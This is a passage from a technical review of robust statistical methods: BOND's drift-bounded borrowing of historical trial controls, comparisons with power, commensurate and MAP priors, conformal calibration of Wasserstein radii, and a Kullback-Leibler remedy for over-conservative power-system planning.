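Power is the chance of detecting a real benefit. Drift within the ball can reduce it in two ways. The test subtracts $wr$ in case the past patients did worse, and if they actually did better, the estimated benefit falls by up to another $wr$. For a true benefit $\theta$ and standard error $s$, and as long as the success rate is at least $r$ from both 0 and 1, the worst-case power in a large trial is

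$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\theta-2wr}{s}-1.96\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. BOND picks the weight that makes this as large as possible. For the example trial, with a true benefit of 0.13, the formula gives the following.

| Radius | Power with all 300 past patients | Power at the best weight | Past patients used at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 66% | 300 |
| 0.02 | 45% | 51% | about 48 |
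| 0.05 | 17% | 49% | 0 |

A small weight $w$ lowers the standard error in the formula by a fraction $w$ times the control group's share of the variance, and that share is about half when the two groups are similar. It also lowers the numerator by a fraction $2wr/\theta$. Borrowing helps only if the first reduction is larger, so as a rule of thumb the radius must be below about a quarter of the benefit the trial aims to detect.

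Kimura and Tamano simulated trials with 200 current patients, 500 past patients and a continuous outcome. The target benefit was 0.3, and the nominal false-positive rate was 2.5 percent. When past and current patients came from the same distribution, power was 40 percent without borrowing and 90 percent for BOND with the correct radius of zero. Power fell to 77 percent when BOND set the radius to 1.5 times the measured distance between past and current outcomes. Sampling error makes that distance positive even without drift, so BOND borrowed less.

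They also applied BOND to a trial of panitumumab, a drug for metastatic colorectal cancer, using 610 past controls from another study. The tumor response rate was 12.8 percent among current controls and 36.7 percent among past ones, a gap of 0.239.

| Radius | Past patients used | Estimated benefit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 294 | 6.5 |
| 0.01 | 221 | 8.0 |
| 0.02 | 159 | 9.6 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 15.0 |
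| 0.10 | 0 | 15.6 |

Kimura and Tamano describe the result at radius 0 as an optimal balance between efficiency and validity, because it has the narrowest confidence interval and remains statistically significant. This is hard to accept, because setting the radius to 0 assumes no drift, which the data contradict. At this radius the method ignores the gap and chooses the weight only to minimize the standard error, and including the past patients cuts the estimated benefit by more than half. With a radius as large as the observed gap, the method would not borrow from the past patients.

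### Shrinkage without a drift budget

Statisticians usually borrow from past data by shrinkage, which pulls the current estimate towards the past one. A power prior counts each past patient as a fixed fraction of a current patient. A commensurate prior sets how closely the two rates should agree. A robust meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior mixes an informative guess with a vague one and gives more weight to the vague one when past and current data conflict. The settings of these priors control how much is borrowed, but none specifies how much drift the analysis can tolerate.

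The table gives percentages from the simulations with a continuous outcome. In the middle column, past patients differed from current patients in characteristics that affected how well the treatment worked. In the last column, the only past data came from controls who did better than current controls. Both of these columns show the worst result as the drift increased from zero to a large value.

| Method | Power without drift | Highest false-positive rate | Lowest power |
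|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 40.2 | 2.7 | 40.0 |
| Full pooling | 89.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Power prior, fraction one half | 76.5 | 98.4 | 0.0 |
| Commensurate prior | 40.6 | 4.2 | 34.8 |
| Robust MAP prior | 73.6 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| BOND, measured radius | 77.3 | 2.7 | 40.0 |

BOND does well because it borrows from past patients when their outcomes look similar to current ones and stops soon after the outcomes diverge. At large drifts it uses only the current patients. However, the theorem assumes a radius fixed in advance, so it does not cover the measured radius used here. Also, each prior in the table ran at only one setting.

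A shrinkage estimate can have the same guarantee. Kimura and Tamano show that, under standard models, these priors also produce weighted averages of past and current results. For a power prior with a fixed weight $w$, subtracting $wr$ from the estimated benefit gives the same protection against false positives. Without the subtraction, the estimate lacks this protection. For example, if the past rate is 0.30 and the true current rate is 0.35 in both groups, pooling all 300 past patients in the example trial produces false positives about 10 percent of the time.

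The test does not strictly need a Wasserstein ball either. Its error depends only on the two groups' average outcomes, so it is enough to assume that the past and current success rates differ by at most $r$. This assumption covers more distributions than the ball does, including one in which past patients were much older but equally likely to respond. In the simulations, the "oracle" radius was the true difference in average outcomes. BOND adds to shrinkage an explicit limit on drift, expressed in percentage points that doctors and regulators can discuss.

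### Learning the radius from earlier problems

Cross-validation cannot estimate the drift needed to set the radius, because the held-out patients come from the same trial as the training patients. Experts can estimate the drift, or it can be estimated from records of how much similar populations differed in the past. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) tests the second approach on problems outside medicine. It uses one model to predict the distribution at the center of the ball and another to predict how far the true distribution will be from that center.

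The predicted radius then needs a safety margin, which Guo gets from split conformal prediction. The method records how far the predicted radius fell short of the true distance in each of $T$ earlier problems that were not used to train the models. For 95 percent coverage, it sorts these shortfalls and adds the one at position $0.95\,(T+1)$, rounded up, to the new prediction. If the new problem is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that it could equally well have been any of them, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 95 percent.

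This takes at least 19 earlier problems. Guo's test on historical stock returns had only 12, so the required position was 13th in a list of 12 and the corrected radius was infinite. To learn a drift budget for clinical trials this way, a sponsor would need 19 earlier pairs of comparable trials. Without a predictive model, the radius would be the largest gap in success rates within any of the 19 pairs, ignoring sampling noise in the gaps.

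Exchangeability is a more demanding requirement than the number of pairs. Guo tested two calibrated methods on 1,000 simulated problems in each of four conditions. One method centered the ball on the ordinary sample, and the other used a neural network to predict the center from side information. The table shows the percentage of problems in which the ball contained the true distribution. The target was 95%.

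| Condition | Sample as center | Predicted center | Predicted center with extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side information within the familiar range | 95.3 | 94.7 | 99.1 |
| Unfamiliar low values | 95.5 | 91.0 | 97.6 |
| Unfamiliar high values | 95.5 | 76.2 | 95.6 |
| Predictive model deliberately misspecified | 68.9 | 19.4 | 33.2 |

Both methods were well calibrated on familiar problems, but their calibration there did not predict the failure under misspecification, where an extra safety margin hardly helped. The percentages are approximate because Guo replaced the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn divergence, which is faster to compute and differed from the exact distance by an average of 25 percent in a small check.

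A radius can also adapt over time. In a sequence of 1,500 simulated observations with an abrupt change, a fixed rule covered 59 percent of the observations. A rule that widened the ball after each miss covered 95 percent, but took 123 observations to recover from the change. A trial that borrows past patients for a single decision can't adapt its radius this way, because it has no such sequence of observations.

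Guo points out a more basic obstacle. Training a model to predict the radius requires the true distance in each training problem, which is never observed in an ordinary application. The distances must come from simulations, repeated environments or a measurable substitute with a known error. A single pair of trials provides one noisy measurement of the gap between success rates.

Better calibration did not lead to better decisions in these experiments. In a newsvendor problem, the calibrated ball covered the true distribution 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.1 percent for a ball centered on the sample with its radius set by resampling. But the calibrated ball's orders were worse, costing an average of 1.22 more than the best attainable, compared with 0.68 more for the other ball. As in the earlier newsvendor example, the radius had no effect on the order, so the difference must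 come from the learned center. An error in the radius matters more in BOND, where the radius affects the decision by determining whether a trial result counts as significant.

### Rare events in the worst case

Someone who cannot estimate the drift may choose a large radius to be safe. In a trial, this can reduce statistical power or leave past data unused. In a problem with rare disasters, it can instead lead to a plan that prepares for little besides those disasters. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026) examine this second problem in power system planning in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*.

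Their small example starts with a capacity of 1.5. Demand is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4, with probabilities of 35, 34, 30 and 1 percent. A unit of new capacity costs 0.4, a unit of power costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 10. The best plan under these probabilities adds 0.5 units, enough for everything except the extreme event, a demand of 4. Each further unit would save 9 when that event occurs, so it is worth adding only if the event has a probability above 0.4/9, or 4.4 percent.

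With a type 1 radius of 0.15, the adversary can move 7.5 percent of the probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4, which uses the whole radius (0.075 × 2 = 0.15). The probability of the extreme event rises from 1 percent to 8.5 percent, and the robust plan adds 1.5 units, three times as much. Doubling the radius would raise the probability to 16 percent.

The overbuilding also depends on the assumption that demand cannot exceed 4. Without that limit, the adversary could add 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to the cost of every plan, so the robust planner would build the same 0.5 units as before, as in the newsvendor example. The limit makes the worst case more realistic, but it also lets capacity reduce the worst-case cost, so the planner buys more.

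Shen and colleagues then planned wind, solar and storage capacity for a five-node test network. They set the radius from the distances between resampled datasets and the original, so it accounted for sampling error but included no deliberate margin for drift. Even so, the worst case raised the probability of the extreme scenario from 2.2 to 15.0 percent.

Their remedy adds a Kullback-Leibler term to the definition of the ball:

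$$(1-b)\,W_1(Q,\hat P)+b\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\ \le\ r,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the original and altered probabilities of scenario $i$, and $b$ sets the weight of the new term. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the Kullback-Leibler term depends on how large the change is in relation to the original probability. In the small example, moving 7.5 percent of the probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4 costs 0.15 in Wasserstein distance, however likely the extreme event was to begin with. The Kullback-Leibler term for that change is 0.117 if the event starts at 1 percent, but only 0.023 if it starts at 20 percent.

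With $b=0.97$ and a recalibrated radius, the worst-case probability of the extreme scenario in the five-node network fell from 15.0 to 7.5 percent. The new plan had half as much energy storage and cost 14 percent less to build. On later data, its total cost under normal conditions was 8.5 percent lower, and the energy shortfall in extreme scenarios was almost the same, at 165.2 megawatt-hours a day compared with 166.4. Shen and colleagues did not test a plan based on the unaltered probabilities on the later data, so the comparison does not show whether either robust plan improves on ordinary planning.

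As in an ordinary Kullback-Leibler ball, the adversary can only reweight scenarios already in the data, which rules out "black swans". The added term has the further drawback of penalizing large increases in the frequency of rare events, although Shen and colleagues motivate their study partly by the effect of climate change on such events. As $b$ rises from 0 towards 1, the worst-case probability of the extreme scenario falls from 15.0 to 3.6 percent. A planner who expects droughts of wind and sun to become four times as common would need a ball that allows a probability of about 9 percent, which requires a smaller $b$ than the one in the study or a larger radius.
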